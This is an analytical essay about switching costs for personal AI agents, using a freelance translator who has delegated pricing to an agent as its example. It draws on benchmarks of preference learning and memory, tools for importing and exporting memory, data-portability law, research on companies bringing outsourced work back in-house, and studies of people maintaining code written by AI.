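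Several experiments show how much the result depends on the model itself. Li and colleagues told four models exactly how a simulated user wanted to be treated. The models nearly always selected the right setting but didn't always follow it. For five settings, including short answers and hidden reasoning, only 60 percent of replies followed the setting well, compared with 95 percent for the other 25. For example, one model selected hidden reasoning but then added a section giving three reasons for its answer.

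The same notes can also lead different models to different conclusions. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 models the same information about 42 people and had them predict each person's survey answers. With the fullest information, Claude Opus 4.5 got 64.5 percent right, but the newer Opus 4.8 got only 59.9 percent. A provider that updates its model can therefore change what an agent concludes about a user, even if the agent's notes stay the same.

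Even a correct list of preferences may not be enough for an agent to serve its user well. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday jobs such as ordering deliveries and booking travel. Given the user's true preferences, DeepSeek's models scored 52.7 out of 100 and Anthropic's scored 51.2. The tests date from May 2026, and the newest models might well do better.

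Their results also raise doubt about whether an agent always has a stable rule. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, attempted each task four times with the user's full history available. It succeeded at least once on 66 percent of tasks but all four times on only 34 percent. On about a third of the tasks, then, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed with the same information. Someone trying to work out its policy from past choices could easily mistake chance for a pattern.

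In one respect, though, an agent's way of weighing things is easier to study than a person's. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines what assistants leave out of their answers, without telling the user, because of stored preferences. It compares pairs of cases that differ only in one belief about the user, so any difference in the answers must come from that belief. The translator could test prices the same way, by giving the agent the same enquiry twice, first from a monthly client and then from an occasional one. The agent can answer a thousand invented enquiries, which an office manager would not sit through. Cowan, David and Foray's argument therefore applies to much of the weighing as well. Somebody could write down a rough version of the agent's rule, at some cost, while the agent is still there to answer.

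### How much a longer history helps

Zhang and colleagues have the most direct evidence on how quickly a model learns unstated preferences. Their 42 participants logged meals, work, shopping, exercise and other daily events for 28 to 44 days, and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 Pro |
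|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 35.0% | 34.7% |
| Log of the first 14 days | 51.2% | 47.8% |
| Full log | 55.0% | 49.1% |
| Full log and a personal profile | 58.9% | 53.9% |
| All of these and a summary based on the survey answers | 73.2% | 67.5% |
| Full log, real events only | not tested | 38.1% |

GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest with the full log, gained 16 points from the first two weeks and only 4 from the remaining two to four weeks. An agent could not reach the 73.2 percent by observation, because the summary, though deliberately vague, drew on the participant's own survey answers.

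The last row gives reason to doubt all the others. A language model invented about half the events in the logs to fill gaps, working partly from the same kind of summary. With only the real events, Gemini 3 Pro's gain over having no information about the user shrank from 14 points to 3, and two other models lost more than half of their gains. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the invented events make the evidence denser but don't create it. That seems too favorable, since most of the improvement disappeared without them. But people log their lives patchily, and an agent that reads every email would have more real material.

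In other tests, too, the first pieces of history helped most. With *PersonaFactor* (2026), a method for personalising a model's answers, performance rose quickly with the first few items of a user's history and then levelled off. *MoF* (2026), another such method, did best on one task with about the 128 most recent interactions. *PRISM* (2026), a recommendation system, showed diminishing returns but no ceiling between 26 and 240 past events. Its improvement in prediction grew roughly as L^0.468, where L is the number of events, so doubling the history made the improvement about 1.38 times as large.

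Too much history can even hurt performance, because the model has to find the relevant part. In *LUCid* (2026), a mid-sized Qwen model answered 74 percent of questions correctly when it saw only the relevant material. With 200 sessions to read, it scored 47.5 percent, barely better than the 46 percent it scored with no history. Chen and colleagues found that agents generally did worse on later tasks as each user's history grew. Hagiu and Wright's model rules out such declines.

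These results are about preferences, and a new agent could apparently learn much of what it needs to know about those within weeks. There is no reason to expect it to learn commitments, or the reasons behind past decisions, as quickly. Each promise is a separate fact, and knowing about fifty earlier ones doesn't help an agent guess the next.

### How often the agent's picture is wrong

Even GPT-6 Astra got 45 of the 100 survey questions wrong after seeing a full log. An agent may leave such gaps in its knowledge open or fill them with guesses. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models only three facts about each of 150 invented people, then set tasks such as choosing a birthday present for the person or describing their flat. Depending on the model, 35 to 49 percent of the claims about the person went beyond what the facts supported.

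Unsupported claims aren't necessarily false, and asking a model to describe a flat it has never seen encourages it to make up details. The rate of unsupported claims ranged from 27 to 59 percent depending on the task. Dash found better results in real use, where 84 percent of ChatGPT's saved memories were grounded in what users had said. The two results are compatible, because a system that saves mostly accurate notes can still add unsupported details when it writes.

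Mistakes may also persist. In a small trial with two invented people, Sun and colleagues had models update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. Most models added inferences steadily, and the five that added fastest removed only 0.4 to 5 percent of earlier inferences. But the models were following instructions to preserve what was already there, so the trial is weak evidence about commercial products.

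Li and colleagues followed four simulated users, based on television characters, through 99 sessions over four months. The agents had to learn how each user liked to work with them, for example whether to ask before acting. Agents with no memory chose correctly 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 45.2 percent for random choice. A summary file raised accuracy to 59.2 percent, but agents using three retrieval systems stayed at about 50 percent.

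Retrieval failed even when the right information had been stored. One user had objected to an unprompted reminder, and all four memory systems had recorded the objection. When the agent next had to decide whether to send a reminder, only the summary file gave it the objection. One retrieval system fetched the earlier reminder without the complaint about it. Across 334 decisions the researchers checked, the three retrieval systems supplied a relevant preference in only seven.

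Agents with the summary file had a different weakness, often applying a preference from the user's private life to their work, or the reverse. When a user's wishes differed between the two, these agents got both right in only 14.4 percent of cases, no better than agents without memory. They handled changes of mind better, but chose correctly both before and after a change only 25.4 percent of the time.

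An agent can do its tasks well and still keep poor notes about its user. In *MemAudit* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), agents helped 50 simulated users with a series of tasks, and a separate model then tried to reconstruct 31 hidden facts about each user from the agent's memory. The agents completed nearly all the tasks, even with no memory. But the reconstructions scored only about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the model could read the whole memory, and less when it had to use the agent's search. The model recovered stable preferences fairly well. One-off experiences were the hardest to recover, because the memory had to connect an event with its circumstances and consequences. A note about the law firm, for example, would have to connect a late delivery in March with a rate of 12 cents.

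## Moving to another agent

The translator might want a different company's agent to handle pricing, rather than take it back. In *Switch to Claude without starting over*, Anthropic promises to import what matters "in under a minute", so that "your first conversation feels like your hundredth". That may be nearly true for someone who uses a chatbot to polish letters. It is less true for the translator, because the import mainly covers what the old assistant noted about its user, and much of what the pricing agent knows is about clients.

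### What a user can take out and bring in

Someone who leaves ChatGPT or Claude can take both their conversations and the assistant's memory, meaning the notes it has made from those conversations, but each requires a different method.

Users can export their conversations as a file by requesting it in the settings. The download link arrives by email, which for ChatGPT can take up to seven days, according to TechCabal's *4 easy steps to move your ChatGPT memory to Claude*. MemoryPlugin, a company that sells a memory tool for AI assistants, notes that ChatGPT's file leaves out the saved memories, and its *How to Copy an Entire Claude Conversation (and Use It Later)* describes the same gap in Claude's file. To keep the memories, the user has to copy them from the settings screen or ask the assistant to write them all out.

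Companies trying to win customers from rivals use that last method for their imports. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt that the user pastes into the old assistant to request every stored memory, in the user's own words where possible, including standing instructions, personal details, projects, tools and corrections. The user then pastes the answer into Claude's settings, and Claude turns it into separate entries.

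Gemini has a similar import feature, described in Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, but also accepts the conversation file itself. A user can upload up to five files a day, each up to 5 gigabytes, and processing may take a day. As of April 2026, Google offered this only to adults with personal accounts outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Meta also imports chat files, according to Tech and Social Cohesion.

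The weak point is that the user has to trust the old assistant's account of what it knows. Tech Policy Press' *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* reports that ChatGPT, when asked what it knew about the user's personal life, gave an answer that didn't fully match its list of saved memories, perhaps because it had also searched old conversations. Claude may also drop personal details unrelated to work during the import, because Anthropic designed its memory to focus on work. Anthropic still calls the import experimental and warns that it doesn't always succeed.

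Some groups want a more reliable way to move an agent's knowledge of its user than copy and paste. The Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* presents a common format for conversation exports that covers messages, context and metadata. In *Memory Belongs to the User*, Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026) propose an open standard for the memory itself, which companies now store in incompatible forms. Neither would help the translator much until the big providers adopted it.

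Another problem is that users can't easily choose what to move. Someone may want to take two years of work to a new assistant but leave out conversations about a health scare. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, has a free tool for this called Selective Memory. It reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on the user's own computer and flags conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. The user decides what to keep or black out, and the tool produces a clean file for the new service.

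The tool finds sensitive conversations with simple keyword and pattern rules, so it will presumably miss some. Users also have to install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time. CDT calls the tool a demonstration meant to prompt action from the big AI companies. Tech and Social Cohesion warns that, for people who live with surveillance, a readable archive of everything they have told a chatbot is dangerous to have on a phone at a checkpoint.

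### What the translator's new agent would know

Suppose the translator pastes in the old agent's memories and connects the new agent to the mailbox. The new agent gets the rule about Sundays if the old agent had saved it. The publisher's ten percent may not be among the memories, but the email is in the sent folder, and an agent can search years of mail far faster than the translator can. It might also work out which client tolerates late delivery by comparing deadlines with delivery dates and reading the replies.

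Much of the context the old provider holds is also in the user's email, so a new agent with access to that email can rebuild that part without an export.

The reason for the law firm's 12 cents is harder to recover. The new agent can find the invoices, but both it and the translator have to guess why that rate was set.

In *Owned AI*, Zinner (2026) calls what is lost in such cases the "working state" around the files. It includes which correction became a rule, who had the authority to approve something, and what happened afterwards. In an invented example, a policy team changes AI vendors and keeps every finished document, but can no longer explain why the documents were written as they were. A software team in the same building doesn't have this problem, because its arguments about each line of code are in a system that didn't belong to the vendor. The translator is in the policy team's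 position if the translator and the old agent settled the law firm's rate in a chat, and closer to the software team's if they settled it by email.

### Experiments with inherited memory

Two recent experiments tested how well one model can use another's records. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, wrote 48 artificial histories with random codes for names and values, so that no model could know the answers from its training. They asked 160 questions about each history, some about a single fact and others about facts that had changed or that contradicted each other.

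Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each wrote a memory of every history. Each then answered the questions from its own memory and from the other model's. The memories were free notes in one version and records with fixed fields, such as project, deadline and date, in another. For comparison, the models also answered with access to the full transcript.

| What the model read | Model answering | Correct with its own memory | Correct with the other's memory |
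|---|---|---|---|
| Free notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Free notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Full transcript | Llama | 71.2% | no separate memory |
| Full transcript | Qwen | 91.1% | no separate memory |

The fixed records moved without loss. But Goyal and Ray designed the fields around the events in their own histories, and nobody can design fields in advance for three years of client email.

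With free notes, scores depended more on which model wrote the notes than on which model read them. Qwen's notes led to scores of about 47 percent with either reader, while Llama's led to 38 percent at best. A user who moved from Llama to Qwen, the stronger model, would have got slightly worse answers, with the score falling from 37.6 to 33.9 percent. A user who moved from Qwen to Llama would have lost nothing. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes had kept 86 percent of the evidence needed to answer the questions, and Llama's only 65 percent.

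Having the new model rewrite the old notes in its own style did not improve its results in a partial test. When it had only the old notes to work from, repair never brought its score back to 90 percent of what it reached with its own notes. With the original history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a typical cost of about 76 cents each. Llama never did, because it hit its output length limit every time.

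Both models are small and were old by the time of the test, and the questions had exact answers, unlike a question such as "How firm should I be with this client?" Still, the practical lesson seems sound. Users who switch agents should take the conversation file as well as the memory summary, even if the new assistant can't read the file yet, because a better model may be able to use it later.

Users can face a smaller version of this problem without changing agents, when their provider replaces part of the system. Goyal and Ray also upgraded the component that turns text into numbers for searching. Converting the whole store for the new component raised accuracy by 11.9 points, but converting half of it raised accuracy by only 5. The system gave no error message, so a user would have noticed only that the agent seemed forgetful.

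In the second experiment, *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had models carry out chains of related tasks, such as a series of purchases that had to be compatible and stay within a budget. Partway through, a different model took over with the full record of the first model's work, including its reasoning, searches and search results.

Models generally did better when they took over from a stronger model than when they did the whole chain themselves, and worse when they took over from a weaker one. This is partly because a stronger model leaves fewer mistakes behind, but the pattern remained when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures. The models also picked up their predecessors' way of working. A large Qwen model normally mentioned the budget more often than a small one did, but about as rarely after inheriting the small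 model's record. The small model normally searched for products in a few words, but wrote detailed searches after reading the large one's.

Replacing the record with a summary weakened this effect. When the large Qwen model took over from the small one, it completed 23.7 percent of the remaining tasks with the full record and 29.9 percent with summaries, still less than when it worked alone from the start. When the small model took over from the large one, using summaries instead of the full record lowered its completion rate from 28.6 percent to 14.7 percent.

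This could matter to someone who leaves an agent because of how it behaves. If the translator thinks the old agent gives discounts too readily, the old negotiations are three years of examples of it doing so. Choi and colleagues didn't test anything like this. Their newcomers copied their predecessors less when the model's reasoning was removed from the records, and an ordinary chat export contains less of that reasoning than the full records did.

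The two experiments seem to conflict, since full transcripts beat notes in the first and summaries sometimes beat full records in the second. How well a summary works depends heavily on who writes it, and in the second experiment the large Qwen model wrote all of them from the full record. For someone moving to a better agent, it probably makes sense to bring everything and have the new agent write the notes.

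### Whether agents will do the moving themselves

Some people expect switching costs to disappear because they consist of tedious work, which agents do cheaply. A new agent could request the export, question the old agent for as long as necessary, and read the mailbox overnight. Then only context that nobody can export would keep the translator with the old agent.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating any measurable work is falling towards the cost of the computing power. Copying preferences from one agent to another looks like work of that sort, so it may become cheap. But the paper also argues that checking the result remains expensive because it takes human time. If the new agent reports that it has imported notes on two hundred clients, the translator can either spend a week reading them or learn of any mistakes from the clients.

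Others expect memory to make switching harder than before. The article on memory power asymmetry discussed earlier takes this view. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* similarly warns that personal context may be consolidated in proprietary systems as companies begin to gain more from understanding individuals over time than from the size of their networks. The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) warns of a return to the old pattern of "trapping users in online services by their own data".

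The products of 2026 partly support both sides. Importing has become easy, which the pessimists might not have predicted. But providers have a reason to make importing easy, because every import brings a customer, and no such reason to improve exports. Claude has a button for starting an import but, according to MemoryPlugin, no dedicated button for exporting memory. Imports also currently depend on the old assistant listing the information it has about the user when asked, and its provider could instruct it not to.

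The optimists are probably right about facts and preferences, which an agent can copy or relearn within weeks. Their case is weaker for reasons and judgment, especially where the provider seals the model's reasoning or deletes it after a month. The provider that the customer wants to leave therefore has some control over how much context stays behind.

### What users do now

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) has the best recent figures on how people choose between assistants. Zou works for Profound, a company in the AI market. In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 American users from an online panel and weighted their answers to match the age and education of AI users in general.

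ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent of users and Gemini for 25 percent. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43 percent used different main assistants for different kinds of task. So trying a rival is easy, but relying on one is less common. The 43 percent figure may understate people's willingness to move, because someone who uses AI for only one kind of task can't be counted as dividing tasks.

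People do move a particular task when they see a reason to. Claude was the main assistant for only 7 percent of users overall but had a third of the coding. The translator is considering something similar, moving the pricing and leaving the calendar where it is. Someone who already uses two agents can also switch between them more easily, because the second already knows something about the user, though each has only part of the information.

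Lock-in alone doesn't explain the answers. People who mainly use Gemini reported the lowest switching costs of any group, yet they were the least likely to divide their tasks, at 38 percent. People who mainly use Claude were the most likely, at 51 percent. Most of those who say they could easily leave are staying anyway, perhaps because they like what they have or don't care enough to look for alternatives.

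A wave of departures would reveal more about lock-in than a survey. Make Tech Easier, a consumer technology site, describes people boycotting ChatGPT because OpenAI had accepted government terms that Anthropic refused. But a boycott is only evidence about lock-in if someone counts how many people left and how many came back because they missed what ChatGPT knew about them.

### Telling inertia from a good fit

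Subscription records don't show whether a user is locked in or stays by preference. Someone who has used the same assistant for two years may have compared it with the others and prefer it, or may be locked in because they would choose a rival today but have never got round to moving.

Economists have studied this problem in supermarket purchases. A household that buys the same margarine every week may like it, or may buy it because it bought it last time. In a 2010 study of margarine and orange juice, Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Peter Rossi found that households were more likely to buy the brand they had bought last time, even after allowing for wide differences in taste between households. They then shuffled the order of each household's purchases. Fixed tastes would have produced the same effect in any order, but the effect disappeared, so buying a brand did make a household more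 likely to buy it again.

In a 2013 paper, Benjamin Handel studied health insurance choices at a large American company. The company changed its plans and made all employees choose again. In later years, anyone who did nothing kept the same plan, even as prices changed and some plans became plainly worse than others. New employees, who had no old plan to keep, chose differently from similar colleagues who did. Handel estimated that the average employee lost about $2,032 a year by not switching plans. Insurance plans don't learn about their members, so inertia can be expensive even without the knowledge an agent accumulates about its user.

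Nobody seems to have a comparable estimate for AI assistants. Zou asked people to rate how much a good match and habit each explained their choice, and people who mainly used Claude rated the match 4.0 out of 5 and habit 3.3. But few people are good judges of their own habits, and someone who has used a product for two years has a strong motive to say it suits them.

The distinction is harder to draw for agents than for margarine. An agent that has worked for the translator for three years does fit better than a new one, because the translator has stayed long enough for it to learn. To find out whether the translator would choose the old agent afresh, someone would have to give both agents the same context and the same week of enquiries, then compare their quotes. Good exports would make that test possible, so they would be useful even to people who ended up staying.

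### The right to take context along

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company, and to pass it on to another company. The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) explains that this right covers what users gave the service and what it observed about them, but not what the system inferred or generated. It adds that the law rarely forces a company to build a working export button.

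The translator's instruction never to quote below 11 cents would count as provided data. A log of which quotes the translator approved, and when, would probably count as observed data. The agent's conclusion that one client will tolerate a week's delay is an inference, so the right doesn't cover it. Of the three, the translator would miss that conclusion most, while the instruction would take only a minute to write out again.

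The right also doesn't oblige another company to accept the data, and Google didn't offer its import feature in the countries where the right applies. The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further for the largest platforms, which have to give users free, continuous access to their data. But it applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, so a popular assistant isn't automatically covered.

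Stronger rights could also lead people to share less about themselves. *Beyond Provenance* models a memory that anyone can copy for free but that stays accurate only with continuing input from the person it describes. Each additional company that uses the memory exposes that person a little more, which gives them a reason to supply less. In this model, portability therefore widens access to existing memory but leaves a smaller stock of it in the long run. Such exposure already happens in practice. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training its models. Wang and colleagues point out that a person who pools data from many platforms at one AI company gives it a fuller picture of themselves than any of those platforms had.

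Portability could also eliminate the early discount in Hagiu and Wright's model, since a provider has little reason to discount its service to win a user whose context any rival can have next month. In the example with two equal firms, a far-sighted user would be no better or worse off, paying more at first and less later. A user who unexpectedly gave up the service after a few months would lose, having paid the higher early price and left before the savings began.

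Neither effect is an argument for locking up people's data, and the first may be weak because it depends on users noticing where the agent's memory of them goes and holding back as a result. Zou found that almost everyone worries about privacy, but that whether they act on that worry depends on how much they know about what their provider does with their data.

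## Taking a decision back

The translator could hand pricing to a new agent and go back to translating. Taking pricing back means doing the old agent's job, with the same clients and deadlines but without the last three years of context. The translator has to find out what is still open, work out why past prices were set as they were, turn general wishes into rules for particular cases, and answer new enquiries in the meantime.

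### What the translator has to rebuild

On the first morning, the translator needs to know what the agent left unfinished. There may be quotes that clients haven't answered, discounts the agent has offered, and weeks it has kept free for someone. Unless the agent kept a list, these are scattered through the mailbox. The publisher will expect its ten percent discount, which is worth $1,260 on a book of 90,000 words at 14 cents a word.

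Copying an old price without knowing the reason for it works until something changes. The law firm's forty-page contract runs to about 12,000 words, so the difference between 12 and 14 cents a word is $240. If the agent cut the rate to make up for one late delivery, the translator could lose $240 on every such contract for years without noticing. If the agent cut it in return for regular work, quoting 14 cents breaks that agreement and may lose the firm's business altogether. Without the reason, the translator also can't work out what to charge if the firm sends half as much work next year.

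Even with all the facts, the translator would still have to decide what to do with them. The translator wants to earn a decent living, keep good clients and have Sundays free, but these wishes don't settle what to charge for a rush job on a Friday afternoon from a loyal client who pays late. Over three years the agent has decided hundreds of such cases, and so has put an implicit price on loyalty, which the translator never had to do. The agent's past choices are some guide, but they reflect its judgment, which the translator may want to change. Until the translator has rules, similar clients will get different prices depending on the day, and some of them may find out. Not all of this effort is wasted, because anyone who wants prices to reflect their own judgment has to do this thinking at some point.

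If the law firm asks on Monday for a quote by Tuesday, the translator has to name a price with most of the mail unread. Taking longer over each quote means fewer mistakes but loses clients who are in a hurry. The translator also learns slowly from mistakes, because clients often don't reply, whether the quote was too high or the project fell through, and the translator can't tell which it was.

### Why a better export helps a person less

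Another agent would need much of the same information as the translator but could take it in far faster. Suppose the old agent handled 20 client emails every working day, or about 14,000 in three years. At half a minute each, the translator would need about 115 hours to read them, nearly three working weeks, while software can load them in seconds.

The translator also has to understand and remember the past messages, whereas an agent can look them up before each reply. A person can search a mailbox too, but only for things they suspect are there, so they wouldn't look for a discount they had never heard of. A new agent could start quoting prices the same afternoon, though the tests described earlier show that agents miss things in long histories, so its prices may not be good.

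With perfect portability, every provider would have to hand over everything its agent had stored, in a format any other agent could use. Changing agents would cost almost nothing. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, the old provider could then charge little more than its own costs, because the customer could leave at once.

The same file would help the translator much less. If the agent had recorded why it cut the law firm's rate, the translator could look up the reason, but would still have to read and understand the file, make rules, and send out quotes while unsure of them. Perfect portability could therefore make agents easy to replace but leave decisions almost as hard to take back as before. It might even make people less likely to take decisions back, since competition would make agents cheaper and better. A regulator who measured only how easily customers change providers would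 see a healthy market, even if hardly anyone could manage to go back to deciding for themselves.

### Companies that bring work back in-house

The closest human parallel is a company that takes back computer systems it had outsourced. For *The strategic choice to continue outsourcing, switch vendors, or backsource*, Whitten, Chakrabarty and Wakefield surveyed organisations that had continued with their supplier, changed suppliers or brought the work back. They asked about several kinds of switching cost, including lost performance, uncertainty, finding staff and learning to do the work in-house. When these costs were high, organisations most preferred to stay with their supplier and least preferred to bring the work back. The appeal of changing suppliers depended on the kind of cost. This suggests that changing suppliers and bringing the work back present different obstacles, and that bringing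 the work back is generally harder.

Nine years later, in *How Decision Maker's Personal Preferences Influence the Decision to Backsource IT Services*, von Bary, Westner and Strahringer (2019) analysed 194 of the 251 complete responses they collected from people with experience of such decisions. Switching costs made companies less likely to bring work back (standardised coefficient −0.278). Neither service quality nor the relationship with the supplier had a significant effect.

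The survey gives only limited support to the idea that companies stay with suppliers they dislike because leaving is too hard. The model explained only 12.5 percent of the variation in decisions, and von Bary and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the questions about service quality. Four of the five questions that measured switching costs in the final analysis were about finding staff and building a team, and only one was about the time needed to explain the company's needs and processes to new employees. The survey is therefore mostly evidence about a shortage of skilled people, whereas the translator is skilled but lacks the context.

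*Information Systems Backsourcing*, a review of 31 publications by von Bary and Westner (2018), cites one study according to which a company can lose so much knowledge that bringing outsourced work back in-house no longer makes economic sense. Another found that outsourcing arrangements last longer when the supplier has acquired much of the knowledge. A third argued that managers bring the work back only after a crisis, such as a threat to the company's survival. JPMorgan Chase could do so more easily when it ended a two-year-old contract with IBM in 2004, because it had merged with Bank One, which already had an efficient IT department.

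Ejodame and Oshri (2018), in *Understanding knowledge re-integration in backsourcing*, studied how companies relearn work they had outsourced, drawing on 14 interviews held in 2013 and 2014 about seven cases in five firms. They argue that clients and suppliers are not equally good at learning, and so disagree with earlier writers who had suggested that bringing work back was much like outsourcing in reverse. When a company outsources work, the supplier learns from the client, and some large suppliers have well-developed methods for this. When the work comes back, the client has to learn from the supplier, a task it seldom faces. By then its own experts may have joined the supplier or retrained for other jobs, and the remaining staff have spent years managing the contract instead of doing the work.

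Management researchers call the missing ability absorptive capacity. People learn more easily about a subject they already know something about, so a client that has lost its knowledge of the work also finds it harder to learn from the supplier. A manager at a carmaker told Ejodame and Oshri that suppliers were "much more proficient at taking things on-board and asking the right questions". Similarly, the translator, who hasn't followed the law firm's account, may not know to ask about the late delivery in March.

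Ejodame and Oshri sort their cases by whether the work needs general or specialised expertise, and by how much it depends on other departments.

| Expertise | Dependence on other departments | Work brought back | How the firm relearned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Low | Processing savings accounts; planning freight | Manuals and scripts |
| General | High | Closing the accounts of customers who had died | Records showing whom to contact in each department |
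| Specialised | Low | Checking cheques for fraud | Guidelines, and experience built up on the job |
| Specialised | High | Running data centres, at three firms | Experienced staff working through problems with other departments |

Freight planning was the easiest task to relearn, and staff needed only a day's training on the new system. Closing a dead customer's accounts was simple enough for the bank to hire non-graduates, but the order of the steps depended on whether the customer had a mortgage, a credit card or a joint account. Staff had to know whom to ask, and one manager said there were "too many exceptions". Cheque fraud work required experience that staff could not get from a manual. For example, a fraudster might write £1,200 with the first digit in disappearing ink, so that the cheque later reads £200. In the data centres, staff needed specialised knowledge and had to work out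 each solution with engineers, buyers and risk managers.

Pricing translations is most like the data centres, though on a tiny scale. Pricing takes knowledge of each client, and a sensible price depends on what else is in the calendar. Since the agent still runs the calendar, a translator who takes back only the pricing has to coordinate with the agent on every quote.

The framework is useful, but there is little evidence for the hardest cases. Nine of the 14 interviews were at the freight company, where the work was easy to relearn, and each data centre case is based on one interview. Ejodame and Oshri also interviewed only clients that had gone ahead, and they didn't measure how long relearning took or what it cost.

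### What documents leave out

Companies could relearn routine work from manuals but needed experience for the rest. Decades earlier, the computer scientist Peter Naur had offered an explanation in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how their program deals with the world, and that the program's text is secondary.

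His main example is a compiler, a program that turns code written by people into instructions for a computer. One group had written a compiler that worked well, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group was highly motivated and had the full program text, notes on its design, and personal advice from the first group. Even so, several of its major proposals made no use of features that the documents discussed at length, and relied on patches that would have ruined the design. The first group spotted the problems at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible but no longer of any use.

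Naur calls what the authors had a theory, a term he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. According to Naur, programmers with a theory of their program know three things that go beyond any documents: which part of the world each part of the program deals with, why each part is the way it is, and how to fit in a new demand. Fitting in a new demand depends on seeing how it resembles ones the program already handles, and Naur thinks nobody can reduce that kind of resemblance to rules.

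The translator lacks the same kinds of knowledge about the agent's prices. The invoices show 12 cents, but not what that price depends on or why the agent chose it. If the law firm now asks for a sworn translation of a court judgment, the translator has to decide whether to price it more like the firm's usual contracts or a rush job for a stranger.

Naur concludes that new programmers can't recover the theory from documents alone. They need to work alongside people who already have it, much as a music student learns by playing under a teacher's guidance. If those people have gone, he thinks a new team should usually discard the old program and solve the problem from scratch. The translator could do something similar by sending every client a new rate card, without finding out why each one pays its current rate. This would cause little trouble with clients who have no special arrangement,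 but the publisher would object, a problem programmers don't face when they discard old code.

Naur's evidence is two examples from experience, with no measurements, and the second group did finish its compiler. His conclusion also seems too strong, since programmers do take over code whose authors have left. He accepts that such an attempt may produce a different theory from the original. That would be a serious problem for a program whose text still follows the old theory, but less so for the translator, who needs a workable way of setting prices, not necessarily the agent's.

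### Taking over code that an AI wrote

Programming now offers a more direct test, because people often have to change code that an AI wrote for them. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) examined more than 1,000 files and about 3,200 changes in 100 popular software projects, and found that people made the large majority of the later changes to AI-generated files. Code is a good test of what portability can achieve, since the person taking over has the complete program text.

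In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers work on three small programming tasks. Each participant wrote one program alone, wrote another with the help of a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked the participants to find them. Until then, participants didn't know the study was about understanding.

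| | Own code | Code written with the model | Code never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |

Using the model made the code harder to check, but it saved much more time than it added. Participants took an average of 14.5 minutes to write their programs with the model and 24.7 minutes without it, and those who had used the model then spent only half a minute longer searching for errors. One participant said of the generated code, "That's a problem for my future self." Participants who copied the most from the model and used the least of their own wording in their requests understood the code less well.

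The translator's situation is closer to the last column of the table, because the agent set the prices without the translator's involvement. Participants took about 2.7 times as long to find an error in code they hadn't seen before as in their own. They checked short programs in the same session, so the figures are weak evidence about three years of decisions.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that edits code itself. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Half used the agent, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only short excerpts of it. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot's help.

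Students who used the agent built better games and finished faster, but they understood their code much less. They did slightly better when adding features, but only because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. An agent can therefore leave someone with good work that they struggle to change. The translator might likewise inherit sensible prices and still handle the next unusual request badly.

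Reading the agent's work more carefully seemed to help, but even the careful students scored below the average for chatbot users. Seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file scored 78 percent on the questions, while six who let changes through automatically by sending another request scored 62 percent. The groups were tiny, and the careful students also knew more about web programming beforehand. Still, *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and Haque, 2025) reports a similar pattern. After writing, people who understood more of the code went back to inspect it 4.7 times as often as people who understood less. In that study, GitHub Copilot improved performance on existing code without improving comprehension.

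People seem never to learn much of this knowledge, rather than learning it and then forgetting it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, 2026), students who used ChatGPT scored higher on their programming tasks (89 percent against 69) but recalled less immediately afterwards (41 percent against 53). Over the next 48 hours, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they forgot. People may remember more if they know they will need the information later. Oertel and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people who relied on an external aid did worse than others on a surprise memory test, but almost as well if they knew the test was coming. A translator who expected to delegate pricing permanently had no reason to remember the details.

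*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict these results. It describes a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants extended the resulting code without AI. They were about as fast, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the earlier developer had used an assistant.

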